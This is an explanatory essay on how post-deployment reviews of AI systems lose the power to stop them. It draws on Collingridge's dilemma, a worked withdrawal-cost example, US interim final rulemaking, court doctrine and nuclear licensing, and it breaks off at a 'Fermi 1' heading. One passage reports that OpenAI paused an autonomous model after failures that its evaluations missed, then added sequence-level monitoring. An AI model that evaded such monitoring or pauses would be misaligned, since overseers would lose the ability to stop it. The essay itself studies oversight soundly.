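# Reviewing AI systems after deployment: how later oversight loses the power to stop them, and how it can keep it

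## Why the timing of a review matters

A safety review of an AI system assesses whether the system should run, and on what conditions. A company committee, a government regulator, or an outside auditor may carry it out. The review may begin before anyone uses the system or after people already depend on it. Reviewers who start late often end up commenting on the system instead of deciding whether it runs.

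Suppose a hospital buys a program that sorts emergency patients by urgency, and its safety committee doubts that the program handles children well. If the committee meets in March, before the program is switched on, and cannot agree, the nurses keep sorting patients as they always have. If it first meets in September, the program has been running for six months, the hospital has moved the sorting nurses to other wards, and ambulance crews write their notes in the program's format. If the committee cannot agree then, the program keeps running, even though its members have the same doubts and evidence as they would have had in March. What would the committee need to be able to stop the program in September?

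### Terms

Deployment means putting a system to real use, whether by the public (external deployment) or by the developer's own staff (internal deployment). The timing of a review determines the default, which is what happens if the reviewing body makes no decision. The system stays out of use by default if reviewers complete the review before deployment, but keeps running by default if they review it afterwards. The default matters in practice because a body short of staff, votes or evidence tends to leave things as they are.

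Withdrawal cost is everything lost by ending a use that has begun: the money already spent, the disruption to users who rely on the system, and the money and effort needed to go back to what came before. It can be small when the old version of a program still works, because the operator may only need to return users to it. But a hospital that no longer has the nurses who used to do the work can't go back until it hires nurses again.

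The burden of proof determines whether the operator must show that the system is safe or the reviewer must show that it is unsafe. American law has used both rules. As McCubbins, Noll and Weingast noted in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), a company had to prove a drug safe before selling it, while the government had to prove a chemical dangerous to keep it off the market. The burden is separate from the default, since a law can leave a system running during a review and still require the operator to prove it safe. In the hospital, though, both would probably shift together, and by September someone will ask the committee to show that a child has come to harm.

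Veto power is the authority to prevent or end a system's use against its operator's wishes, together with the practical ability to have that decision obeyed. If a hospital uses an AI system to sort patients and nobody else there can do it, a committee may have the authority to order the system shut off, but it lacks the practical ability to have the order obeyed.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known account of the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, he argued, people can still control it but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

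Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the smog or the lead in the petrol. By the time everyone could see the damage, decades later, change had become very hard. Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that this happens because other things grow up around a technology and entrench it, so changing the technology means changing them too.

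Collingridge thought that people choosing a new technology decide in ignorance, without even a list of the possible outcomes, so he did not expect better forecasting to solve this problem. He concentrated on the other half of the problem, keeping the cost of late control low. In his sense, a good decision is one whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo at little cost. Genus and Stirling report that he used "control cost" to mean the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision, and that he advised preferring options with low fixed costs where nobody knows the control cost in advance. He also listed warning signs, including long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure, which he drew from cases such as nuclear power, high-rise housing and the space shuttle.

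Croy objects that keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, so a developer has to decide how much to spend on it. That decision depends on how bad the mistakes are likely to be, which Collingridge says no one can predict. In 1908, for example, estimating the cost of monitoring air pollution was no easier than foreseeing the pollution. Croy adds that a less flexible approach may be reasonable when a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS. He thinks most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, and that predictions about them are reliable to some degree.

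This seems right, and it makes the dilemma more useful. Before deployment, reviewers usually have some estimate of the danger from tests or from similar systems. Afterwards they have a better estimate, but acting on it is harder. How useful the better estimate is depends on how much harder.

### The accomplished fact

Collingridge describes late control as slow and expensive. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, American political scientists and economists, gave a reason late control can fail even when everyone sees the problem immediately and reversing it would cost no money.

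In articles published in 1987 and 1989, they studied how Congress and the President control federal agencies. An agency that wants to make a rule must ordinarily publish a proposal and take public comments before issuing it, a process called notice and comment. Some rules also require a trial-type hearing and a written record of evidence. People have long complained about the delay, but the three argued that it serves a political purpose. Because the agency must move slowly and in public, it cannot present politicians with a *fait accompli*, and they have time to act while the old policy is still in force.

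McCubbins and colleagues use a small model to show why that time matters. Three legislators each have a policy they like best, a bill needs two votes, and only the committee chair, who is one of the three, may propose bills. The chair makes a deal with the first legislator and together they pass a law. The agency then carries out a different policy, which becomes the status quo, meaning the policy that stays in place if the legislature does nothing. When the chair tries to correct this, the best bill that can pass is one the second legislator will support, and it leaves the chair and the first legislator worse off than their original deal did. They cannot restore that deal, even though the legislators' preferences have not changed and they have monitored the agency perfectly.

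A version with the House, the Senate and the President is starker, since each of the three can block a bill. If any one of them prefers the agency's version to the original law, it will block a bill to restore that law, just as it could have blocked the law in the first place. Meanwhile, people who gain from the new policy have begun to organise to defend it. McCubbins and colleagues found this pattern in air pollution law, where courts read into the Clean Air Act a duty to prevent significant deterioration of air quality. They concluded that Congress and the President could not substantially undo this, because the two chambers and the White House no longer wanted the same thing.

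The model covers a single round, and the paper acknowledges that repeated dealings allow more complicated outcomes. An AI company is also not an agency with a mandate from Congress. But the mechanism requires only a change in the default and some people who would lose if it were reversed, and releasing a popular product creates both. A regulator who can decide alone is better placed than a legislature that must assemble a majority, at least until the decision reaches a court or a minister. American agencies can also avoid the delay by issuing an interim final rule, a federal regulation that takes effect first and asks for public comment afterwards.

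### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic separates the effects of time, cost and knowledge. Let a system be worth +100 to society over its whole life if it is harmless and −200 if it is harmful, and let p be the probability that it is harmful. Keeping it out of use is worth 0. Before deployment, the expected value of approving it is

100 × (1 − p) − 200 × p = 100 − 300p.

This falls below zero when p exceeds 1/3, so above 1/3 the reviewer should refuse.

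Now let the reviewer first meet when a tenth of the stakes lies in the past. Ten units of benefit, or twenty of harm, have already happened and no decision can alter them. What remains is +90 or −180, and continuing is worth

90 × (1 − p) − 180 × p = 90 − 270p.

If withdrawal caused no loss, the reviewer should still stop the system when p exceeds 1/3, because 90 − 270p reaches zero at the same point. Reviewing later does not by itself change the threshold. But suppose withdrawal causes a loss of 150. Stopping is then better than continuing only if 90 − 270p is less than −150, which requires p to exceed about 0.89. If a system has an even chance of being harmful, a reviewer should therefore refuse it in March but leave it running in September.

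The example so far assumes that the late reviewer learns nothing from the delay. Now suppose that p is 0.3, which is low enough to approve the system, and that the first tenth of its use reveals whether it is harmful. Without a later review, the system's expected value is 100 − 300 × 0.3 = 10. With a later review, a harmless system (probability 0.7) runs to the end and yields 100. A harmful one (probability 0.3) does 20 of damage in the first tenth, and the reviewer then chooses between a further 180 of harm and the loss from withdrawing it.

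- If withdrawal is free, the harmful case costs 20 in all. The expected value is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 = 64, which is 54 more than without the review.
- If withdrawal costs 150, the harmful case costs 20 + 150 = 170. The expected value is 70 − 51 = 19, a gain of 9.
- If withdrawal costs 180, stopping is no better than letting the harm run. The expected value is 70 − 60 = 10, and the gain is nothing. Above 180 the reviewer should not withdraw at all.

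| Cost of withdrawal | Result if harmless | Result if harmful | Expected value | Added by the later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No later review | +100 | −200 | 10 | – |
| 0 | +100 | −20 | 64 | 54 |
| 150 | +100 | −170 | 19 | 9 |
| 180 or more | +100 | −200 | 10 | 0 |

In each row, the gain is 0.3 × (180 − cost of withdrawal), with a minimum of zero. The reviewer in the bottom row has the same information as the reviewer in the top row, but acting on it would gain nothing.

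The calculations also assume that the operator always obeys. If it obeys only half the time and carries on otherwise, the gains halve, from 54 to 27 and from 9 to 4.5.

Easy withdrawal also changes the initial decision to deploy a system. If a later review is certain and withdrawal causes no loss, starting is worth 100 × (1 − p) − 20 × p = 100 − 120p, where p is the probability that the system is harmful. This stays positive until p reaches 0.83, so a reviewer can reasonably approve a trial of a system that is probably harmful. Without a later review, the same reviewer should refuse once p reaches 1/3. If withdrawal causes a loss of 150, the limit with a later review drops to 0.37, only slightly above 1/3.

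### Whose loss counts

The example treats the 150 as a loss to society, and society does bear part of the loss when a real system is withdrawn. If the hospital switches its program off, patients will wait longer while the nurses come back and relearn the work. The patients did nothing to cause this, and a committee that ignored them would harm them in the name of safety. Harm of this kind is a sound reason to keep a system running.

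Other consequences of stopping a system affect only the operator, such as lost profit or the embarrassment of a recall. Money already spent is gone whatever the decision. A reviewer who praised the system in public or approved an earlier version will look foolish or late. None of these is a reason to keep a harmful system running, but they all put pressure on the people deciding.

Suppose that, of the 150 lost by withdrawing the system, 50 falls on society and 100 on the operator and the reviewer's reputation. If only society's loss counts, the reviewer should withdraw the system when 90 − 270p is less than −50, which happens when p exceeds 0.52. At p = 0.7, a reviewer who counts the whole 150 leaves the system running. Society's expected loss is then 99, compared with 50 if the reviewer had stopped it.

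Scrapping equipment that could have been useful elsewhere is a loss to society. Shareholders are members of society too, but a reviewer who counted all of the operator's losses would let any operator avoid refusal by spending heavily before the review begins. Operators also have an incentive to describe private losses as public ones, so a late reviewer needs an estimate of the losses from withdrawal that does not come from the operator.

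### The case for deciding late

Reviewing early can block harmless systems, and this loss is easy to miss because nobody finds out that they were harmless. If p is 0.4, a reviewer with only one chance to decide should refuse, even though the system has a 60% chance of being harmless. With a later review and a free exit, the same system is worth 100 − 120 × 0.4 = 52.

OpenAI has made this reasoning its policy under the name iterative deployment. Fortune (2025) describes the practice as releasing AI systems, learning from how people use them, and refining the safety measures accordingly. OpenAI argues in *How we think about safety and alignment* that AI advances continuously rather than in a single leap, so the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Releasing systems in steps also gives society time to adapt.

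There is evidence that using a system reveals problems that tests miss. After two years of selling access to GPT-3, an early language model, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a stronger example. The company gave some of its staff access to a model built to work alone for long periods, and saw failures that its existing evaluations had not captured. It paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately, and then restored limited access. This is the company's account of its own conduct, but the failures it reports are specific and unflattering. The case belongs at the top of the table because the users were a small group of employees and the company could stop the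 use by its own decision, so withdrawal was easy and did not require overruling anyone.

A second argument for acting late comes from the law of accidents. Instead of judging a product in advance, the state can let people sell it and make them pay for the harm. The operator, who often knows more about the product than any official, then has its own reason to hold back a dangerous one. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations that decide between this and regulation:

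- whether private parties or the public authority know more about the risk;
- whether those who cause harm could pay for all of it;
- whether anyone would actually sue them;
- what each arrangement costs to administer.

Liability is favoured when private parties know more about the risks than regulators do. It stops working when those parties can't pay for all the harm they cause or can escape being sued. Suppose an operator keeps the full gain of 100 if its system is harmless but can lose at most 50 if the system is harmful, because that is all it has. If p is the probability of harm, the operator's expected gain is 100 × (1 − p) − 50 × p = 100 − 150p. It will therefore deploy at any p below 2/3, which is double the level at which society should refuse.

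In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that using both instruments together is generally best, since regulators err because their information is imperfect, and liability fails because some parties escape suit or cannot pay. He thought the state should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. A large AI developer can pay for much ordinary harm but could not pay for a catastrophe. Few people will sue when harm is spread thinly over millions of them or when nobody can trace it to one system.

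### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

Learning from use is valuable only if there is still a decision it can inform. Economists worked out the consequences in the 1970s for decisions about wild land. If people leave a valley alone this year, they can still dam it next year, but once they flood it, they cannot get it back. If they expect to learn more about what the valley is worth, leaving it alone has extra value because they can use what they learn. This is called option value, or quasi-option value in the technical literature, and the standard source is Arrow and Fisher (1974), *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Even a decision-maker who has no preference for caution and cares only about the average outcome should count it.

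Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to AI. In their model each sector of the economy can stay with an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to bring a disaster, and if it does, a sector already using it is stuck with it with probability η. (Their illustration is chatbots in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.) A planner should let a sector switch only when

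αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) − (α − δ)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)].

The left side is the immediate gain, which is the output of the new technology, αQₙ, minus that of the old, Qₒ. The right side is the expected loss, where μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and the bracket is the lasting damage to a sector that cannot switch back. Within the bracket, δ is the harm, gₙ and gₒ are the growth rates of the new and old technologies, and ρ is the discount rate. Each year without a disaster lowers μ, so more sectors meet the condition and adoption speeds up.

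With plausible numbers, the process is slow. Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 percent chance of disaster, an average wait of twenty years before it appears if it is coming, damages of one to five times a sector's output, and an even chance of being stuck with the technology. After twenty years without a disaster, the estimated chance that one is coming falls only to about 8 percent. Full adoption should take about forty years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and almost sixty if it grows by 3.8 percent. Adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster because the potential damage grows with its abilities. Private firms bear only part of that damage, so without regulation they adopt too early.

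These figures are illustrative and rest on a stated assumption that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether many sectors use the technology or none do. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, changes that assumption and reaches the opposite recommendation. If regulators learn about harms from actual use, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals the harms sooner, and the case for it is stronger if adoption is reversible. Economic Policy's summary, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as effects that are hard to assess without real use.

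In the worked example, the choice between waiting and starting at once can depend on whether the truth comes out without use. With p still at 0.3, if the truth comes out after the same interval whether or not anyone uses the system, waiting means giving up the first tenth and then admitting only a harmless system, for an expected value of 0.7 × 90 = 63. Starting at once is worth 64 if withdrawal is free, but each unit of withdrawal cost reduces that by 0.3, so waiting is better once withdrawal costs more than about 3.3. If only use reveals the truth, waiting provides no information, and starting at once is worth 19 even with a withdrawal cost of 150.

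Which assumption holds depends on the harm. Laboratory tests can show before release whether a model will explain how to make a poison, but not how it will affect a generation of pupils. Schooling is the awkward case for both papers, since it appears in one as a harm that people can discover only through use and in the other as a use they may be unable to reverse.

The two models agree on reversibility. If η is zero in the planner's test, the right side is also zero, and a sector should switch as soon as the new technology is more productive, which is close to what Gans recommends. Their practical proposals are also similar. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a regulatory sandbox, in which low-risk sectors may use the technology freely while the state bars the most dangerous ones until more time has passed. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* argues for small-scale experiments that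 identify harms while it is still possible to limit the damage. For a single AI system, the equivalent is a staged release, which opens the system to a few users first and requires a separate decision before each expansion. Few people rely on the system in the early stages, so stopping it then causes little disruption.

Such a trial protects people only from harms that appear during the trial and don't spread beyond it. A two-month trial will miss a fault that takes two years of use to appear. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, cannot recall the copies, so the trial has to end before publication if the reviewer is still to be able to refuse.

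## Rules that take effect before the public is heard

A staged release requires a decision before each expansion of use. Some American regulations, by contrast, bind everyone from the first day, and the public comments afterwards. Federal agencies more often ask for comments first. Because they use both orders under the same statute, comparing their rules is a good way to see what difference the order makes. Under either order, commenters can only persuade the agency or give a court grounds to set the rule aside, and both are harder once people are already obeying the rule.

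### The ordinary order and the reversed one

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the ordinary rulemaking process, known as notice and comment. The account below follows *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

1. The agency publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice gives the legal authority for the rule and either its terms or a description of the issues.
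2. Anyone may send in written comments, and the agency may also hold public meetings.
3. The agency considers the comments and adopts, changes or drops the proposal. If it adopts a rule, it must publish a statement of the rule's basis and purpose, and courts expect that statement to answer significant objections.
4. The rule takes effect at least 30 days after publication. For a major rule, which usually means one that affects the economy by $100 million or more a year, the wait is 60 days.

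This takes months and sometimes years. The old law stays in force throughout, so if the agency loses interest halfway, nothing changes.

An agency issues an interim final rule before taking public comments, and usually promises to answer the significant ones in a later final rule. If it never issues that final rule, the interim rule normally stays in force.

Agencies that issue rules before hearing from the public usually rely on the "good cause" exception. It lets an agency skip prior comment if it finds that asking would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest", and the agency must publish its reasons. GAO gives an example of each. In 2013 the Department of Education said comment was impracticable because Congress's changes to a student loan programme would apply before a comment period could end. In 2020 the Drug Enforcement Administration called comment unnecessary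 for a rule that only copied a new statute into its regulations. In 2021 four agencies argued that delaying rules against surprise medical bills would be contrary to the public interest because patients might put off treatment for fear of the cost. Other exceptions cover matters such as grants and military affairs, and Congress sometimes tells an agency to skip prior comment.

These are sensible reasons for haste. But the agency itself decides whether they apply, and a court reviews that decision only if somebody sues, usually after the rule has taken effect.

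Agencies have another quick procedure that gives objectors much more power. In a direct final rule, meant for routine matters, the agency announces that the rule will take effect on a certain date unless someone objects. If an adverse comment arrives in time, the agency must withdraw the rule before that date and either start again with an ordinary proposal or drop it. An objection can therefore stop the rule even if it doesn't persuade the agency. In practice, though, the agency still decides whether a comment warrants withdrawal. GAO reviewed 12 major direct final rules, 11 of them from the Department of Energy, and the agencies withdrew none.

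### How often agencies answer late comments

GAO's 2026 study covered all 116 major interim final rules that executive agencies issued without a prior proposal between 20 January 2013 and 20 January 2025. These made up about a tenth of all major rules in that period. Two analysts independently reviewed the documents for each rule, and a third settled their disagreements. Agencies claimed good cause for 82 of the rules, but GAO did not judge whether those claims were justified.

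Agencies asked for comments on 115 of the 116 rules and received them on 109. The number of comments on a rule ranged from one to more than 120,000. But agencies reissued only 52 as final rules, and in 49 of those they documented how they had considered the comments. The other 64 rules (55%) had no later final rule, and GAO could not assess whether agencies had addressed the comments on them.

Agencies nearly always ask for comments, but more often than not they never formally answer them. Some of the unanswered rules may have been temporary ones that didn't need a permanent version. Agencies issued 55 of the 116 rules in response to COVID-19, and 30 of those set terms for the Paycheck Protection Program, an emergency loan scheme for small businesses that has since closed. GAO does not report how many of the 64 were of this kind. The figure of 49 out of 52 is also limited evidence that comments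 had an effect, since an agency can document a comment and change nothing, and GAO did not measure how much the comments changed the rules.

GAO's earlier study, *Federal Rulemaking* (2012), did count changes. It examined 123 major rules from 2003 to 2010 that had no prior proposal. Agencies had asked for comment on 77 of these and followed up 51 with a new rule. They changed the text in 31 of those 51, most often because of the comments.

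| | 2012 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Major rules examined | 123 | 116 |
| Agency asked for comment afterwards | 77 | 115 |
| Agency issued a later rule | 51 | 52 |
| Agency changed the text | 31 | not measured |

The share of rules with requests for comment rose from 63% to 99%, mostly because GAO chose the rules differently in its two studies. The newer study covers interim final rules, which by definition invite later comment. The older one covers all major rules issued without a proposal, including 35 whose content the agency could not alter. Agencies requested comment on 88% of the 88 rules they could alter. The share of requests that led to a later rule fell from about two thirds to under half, though the pandemic may explain much of that drop.

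The 2012 figures show that public comments can change a rule even after it takes effect. In September 2009 the Department of Homeland Security issued an interim rule on screening air cargo. In August 2011, after the public objected, the department removed two of the rule's requirements, which made it cheaper to follow. By then the requirements had been in place for almost two years. But agencies also received 4,627 comments on a rule defining a pre-existing medical condition, and GAO found no published response.

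GAO recommended that the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees rulemaking for the President, issue guidance encouraging agencies to reply. The Office disagreed that the guidance would offer substantial benefits. GAO's web page for *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) still lists the recommendation as open, with a note that the Office plans no further updates.

Neither study can show whether the same comments would have changed more if they had come earlier. That would require a comparison with similar rules that agencies had proposed first, which GAO did not make. A fair comparison would be hard, because agencies skip the proposal in emergencies and when Congress has dictated a rule's content, which leaves less to change. The 31 amended rules may also make late comment look more effective than it is. An agency has to issue another rule to amend an interim one but can leave it alone if satisfied,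 so the rules with a follow-up probably include a disproportionate share of changes. Agencies changed 40% of all 77 rules on which they asked for comment.

### Whether late comment can repair the mistake

When an agency has good cause to issue a rule without first asking for public comment, the law does not require it to ask afterwards. The difficult cases arise when a court rejects the claim of good cause after the agency has already collected comments and issued a final rule. Hickman and Thomson (2016), in *Open Minds and Harmless Errors*, found that federal appeals courts had dealt with such cases in at least five ways.

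Most of these rulings came from one dispute. In March 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a list of areas that failed national air quality standards, which exposed them to stricter requirements. It took no public comments beforehand, arguing that Congress's deadlines left no time. It accepted comments for the next 60 days, and in September it confirmed many of the listings. States, cities and companies sued. Two appeals courts accepted the EPA's argument about the deadlines, and others rejected it.

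The Third Circuit, a regional appeals court, held that the later comment period did not cure the error. It reasoned that officials are still open to argument before a rule is final, but afterwards the objector "must come hat-in-hand" to an agency that is likely to resist change. The Fifth Circuit worried that if late comment were enough, an agency could skip the proposal, invite comments later and republish the same rule before any court could act. Both courts were making the same accomplished-fact argument as the political scientists.

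Hickman and Thomson also argue from psychology that officials who have publicly committed to a rule and begun to enforce it tend to treat criticism as an obstacle. Members of the public who expect this may not bother to comment. A Treasury official said in conversation that the department puts much more effort into temporary tax regulations than into proposed ones, because the temporary ones bind people immediately. If that is typical, late commenters first see a rule when its writers are most committed to it.

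A strict approach could, however, leave the public with no hearing at all, because an agency that honestly isn't sure whether it has good cause has less reason to invite comment if judges will ignore the result. Striking down every rule made this way would also unsettle people who had relied on some of them for decades. Courts therefore looked for a test to separate real reconsideration from pretence.

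The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, asked whether the agency had kept an "open mind". It presumed the agency had not, unless the agency made a "compelling showing" that it had. An agency could do that by changing the rule in response to comments or by answering them thoroughly. EPA failed this test because it had made no significant changes after the challenger's comments. The Internal Revenue Service passed in a 2011 tax case without changing its rule, because it had received one comment and answered it thoroughly. As Hickman and Thomson point out, judges can't read officials' minds, and an agency that knows the test can write a long reply without reconsidering its rule.

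Other courts asked whether the failure to publish a proposal had done any harm. The Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to take account of "prejudicial error", so they don't strike down a rule over a harmless mistake. In 2007 the Attorney General used an interim rule to extend a new registration law to people convicted of sex offences before it was passed. A man named Johnson challenged his prosecution under the rule. The Fifth Circuit ruled against him in 2011, partly because the Attorney General had already considered his arguments and reached the same result after a later round of comments, and partly because Johnson had not taken part in that round.

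Four other appeals courts refused to follow this reasoning. Under it, an agency could excuse its failure to take early comment simply by reaching the same decision after late comment. The Third Circuit went further and counted the late comments against the government, because they suggested alternatives to covering every past offender and the Attorney General had not discussed those alternatives in his interim rule.

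Hickman and Thomson object that the Johnson approach puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because the challenger has to show what an earlier comment would have achieved even though the agency broke the procedure. The hospital committee faces the same demand in September. Hickman and Thomson propose that courts presume such rules invalid unless the agency rebuts the presumption with evidence of how it responded to comments and why it didn't seek them first. An agency would still get some credit for a sincere late hearing, but it would no longer benefit from a sham one.

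### Little Sisters of the Poor

The law moved the other way in 2020 with the Supreme Court's decision in *Little Sisters of the Poor Saints Peter and Paul Home v. Pennsylvania*, which concerned exemptions from a federal requirement that health plans cover contraception. In 2017 the responsible departments issued two interim final rules, one widening an existing religious exemption and the other creating a moral exemption. They then took comments for 60 days, and in 2018 they issued final rules that were almost the same. The Third Circuit blocked the final rules, finding that the departments had lacked good cause to issue the interim rules before taking comments and had not considered the comments with an open mind.

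The Supreme Court reversed. It held that the interim rules contained everything the Act requires in a notice of proposed rulemaking, whatever their title. It also rejected the open-mind test, because the Act sets the maximum procedure that courts may require and does not mention open-mindedness. The departments had satisfied the Act by inviting comments, explaining their final rules and publishing them more than 30 days before they took effect. The Court therefore did not consider whether the departments had good cause to issue the interim rules before taking comments.

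Hickman and Thomson (2023), in *Textualism and the Administrative Procedure Act*, write that the decision, on its widest reading, lets an agency bind the public first and consult it later, with or without good cause, and do nothing with the comments except receive them. They think a later court could read the decision more narrowly. The justices were mainly interested in religious freedom, and officials had heard the objections before they wrote the interim rules, because the public had already commented on contraceptive coverage in several earlier rounds. The health care statute also expressly permitted interim final rules, which most statutes do not, although the Court did not rely on that.

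The narrower reading fits the facts better. Even so, the decision removed the one test that required an agency to show it had seriously considered late comments. The decision concerned the final rules of 2018, so someone who sues while only an interim rule is in place can still argue that the agency lacked good cause. The agency can weaken that argument by finishing its final rule before the court decides.

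### Unlawful rules that stay in force

A rule can stay in force even after a court finds it unlawful. Courts normally vacate (cancel) such a rule, but they can instead send it back to the agency for correction and leave it in place in the meantime, a remedy called remand without vacatur. The Eighth and Ninth Circuits did this with EPA's air quality listings. The Third Circuit suspended the requirements only for the parties that had sued, since cancelling the listings would have endangered the control of air pollution.

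The D.C. Circuit, which uses the remedy most, considers how serious the agency's error was and how disruptive canceling the rule would be. That disruption tends to grow the longer the rule stays in force, so an agency that skipped the proposal can cite the consequences of its own haste as a reason to keep the rule. But canceling a rule can also harm people who had no part in the mistake, such as residents who would breathe dirtier air while EPA corrected it.

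Hickman and Thomson see one real advantage in the remedy. An agency acting under a court order, with only a few challengers to answer, is more likely to take their comments seriously. One study they cite found that the D.C. Circuit used the remedy in 73 cases between 1972 and 2013, and other appeals courts in only ten. Another found that in a third of the cases it examined, agencies took more than five years to resolve the court's concerns. Agencies tended to enforce the rule as though they had won and to give the correction a low priority. One judge complained that the remedy "sometimes invites agency indifference".

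Legal scholars disagree about how forgiving courts should be when agencies make errors. Nicholas Bagley argued in *Remedial Restraint in Administrative Law* (2017) that courts cancel agency decisions too readily, often with consequences out of all proportion to the error. Christopher Walker replied in *Against Remedial Restraint in Administrative Law* (2017), defending the ordinary practice of sending flawed decisions back to the agency. Bagley's point about proportion is hard to deny when a small error would undo a large programme, but it is much less persuasive when the agency chose to skip the hearing and gained time by doing so.

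A deadline would remove much of the difficulty. A court could leave the rule in force for, say, nine months and order it cancelled automatically after that unless the agency had finished the correction. The public would avoid a sudden disruption, and the agency would lose the rule if it delayed.

### The environmental regulations of 2025

The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. From 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a small body in the President's office, set detailed regulations for these studies, relying on an order President Carter had issued in 1977.

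On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked Carter's order and directed the Council on Environmental Quality to propose rescinding the regulations within 30 days. On 3 February a federal court in North Dakota struck down their most recent version, holding that the Council had no power to make binding rules. On 25 February, instead of only proposing to rescind the regulations, the Council removed them altogether through an interim final rule, *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025), with effect from 11 April. Comments were due by 27 March, but another passage in the rule gave the deadline as 11 April, and the Council had to issue a correction.

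The Council defended the procedure by arguing that an interim rule satisfies the law if it contains everything a proposal must contain, which is close to what the Supreme Court had said in *Little Sisters*. As a fallback, it claimed good cause, because agencies were confused about the status of the regulations and needed a quick answer. It also argued that the removal would not harm anyone who had relied on the regulations, because they bound only government agencies, which could keep using their own similar procedures.

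Of about 108,385 submissions, the Council classed about 90,123 as form letters from organised campaigns and counted about 457 as unique comments. Several people asked for more time, one for at least 90 more days. Some objected that commenting was meaningless when the rule would take effect 15 days after the comment period closed.

By early July, before the Council had answered, the Departments of Energy, the Interior, Agriculture and Transportation, among others, had revised or withdrawn their own environmental procedures, many also by interim final rule. On 29 July an appeals court vacated the North Dakota decision, which the Council had cited as one of its reasons for acting quickly. The Council maintained that this made no difference to its regulations because it had already removed them.

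On 8 January 2026 the Council on Environmental Quality issued its final rule, *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). The Council summarised the comments, responded to them and adopted the interim rule "without changes". In February 2025 it had written that it "may lack authority" to issue binding regulations without Carter's order. In the final rule it wrote that it did lack that authority and that no comment had changed its view. The White House's *CEQ Fixes Decades-Long Permitting Failure Through Deregulation* (2026) presented the final rule as the last administrative step in a reform that had "already delivered" results.

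The Council would very probably have reached the same conclusion if it had published an ordinary proposal, because the President had withdrawn the order on which the regulations were based and the Council doubted its own power to keep them. But the regulations would have stayed in force while it considered the comments, instead of being gone for nearly nine months before it replied. Agencies would have had less reason to rewrite their procedures, and a court or a hesitant official would still have had regulations to preserve. By January 2026, accepting the objections would have meant restoring the Council's regulations and asking a large part of the government to revise its procedures again.

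### Repeals with no comment at all

The Council asked for public comment, but in April 2025 a presidential memorandum directed agencies to finalise repeals of regulations without notice and comment wherever the good cause exception allows. GAO recounts that the memorandum built on a February order telling agencies to look for regulations that might be unlawful or exceed their statutory authority. In October the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on speeding up the review of deregulatory actions.

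GAO's figures stop on 20 January 2025, so they include none of these repeals, and GAO considers the long-term effect on rulemaking still unknown. Agencies used the same legal exception for student loans and medical bills, but the general instruction to use it for repeals is new. The usual argument from urgency is weaker for repeals. A new emergency programme may be useless if it arrives late, whereas a regulation that has been in force for decades can usually stay in force for another few months while the public comments, unless it is doing serious harm.

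An agency with good cause has no duty to invite comment afterwards, or to answer any that arrives. If it asks for none, objectors lose the chance to put evidence on the record before they go to court. Once the repeal takes effect, the regulation stays repealed unless someone convinces a judge that the agency lacked good cause, or persuades a later administration to make the rule again, which would ordinarily start with a proposal and a comment period.

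## Nuclear plants: licensing in two steps

Anyone who objects to a rule already in force has to persuade somebody to undo it. Opponents of American nuclear plants were in a better position, because even a finished plant couldn't run until the government licensed it. Strictly speaking, this was a review before deployment, since the reactor stayed off if the government did nothing. But the officials deciding whether to license a plant knew that the company had already spent most of the money.

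### A permit to build and a licence to run

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors and put the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge of licensing them. The U.S. Supreme Court described the procedure in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). A company first obtained a construction permit. It then built the plant and applied for an operating licence, which the AEC could grant only after finding that the plant would operate with "adequate protection" for the public's health and safety.

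The Act did not say how sure the AEC had to be about safety before construction, so the AEC set the standard by regulation. If a company could not yet supply all the technical information, the AEC could issue a provisional permit with only reasonable assurance that "a facility of the general type proposed" could run at that site without undue risk. The company would supply the rest later, and the AEC would then judge the final design. By 1961 the AEC had used this procedure for nine experimental power reactors.

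Reactor designs were changing quickly, and engineers expected to solve some problems during construction. Requiring a final design at the start would have blocked most projects or locked them into designs made when engineers knew the least.

Utility executives and Senator Hubert Humphrey objected to the scheme for opposite reasons. The executives told Congress in 1954 that a company might spend large sums on a reactor and then be refused permission to run it. Humphrey worried that the AEC, having allowed the spending, would feel obliged to let the plant run.

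### Fermi 1

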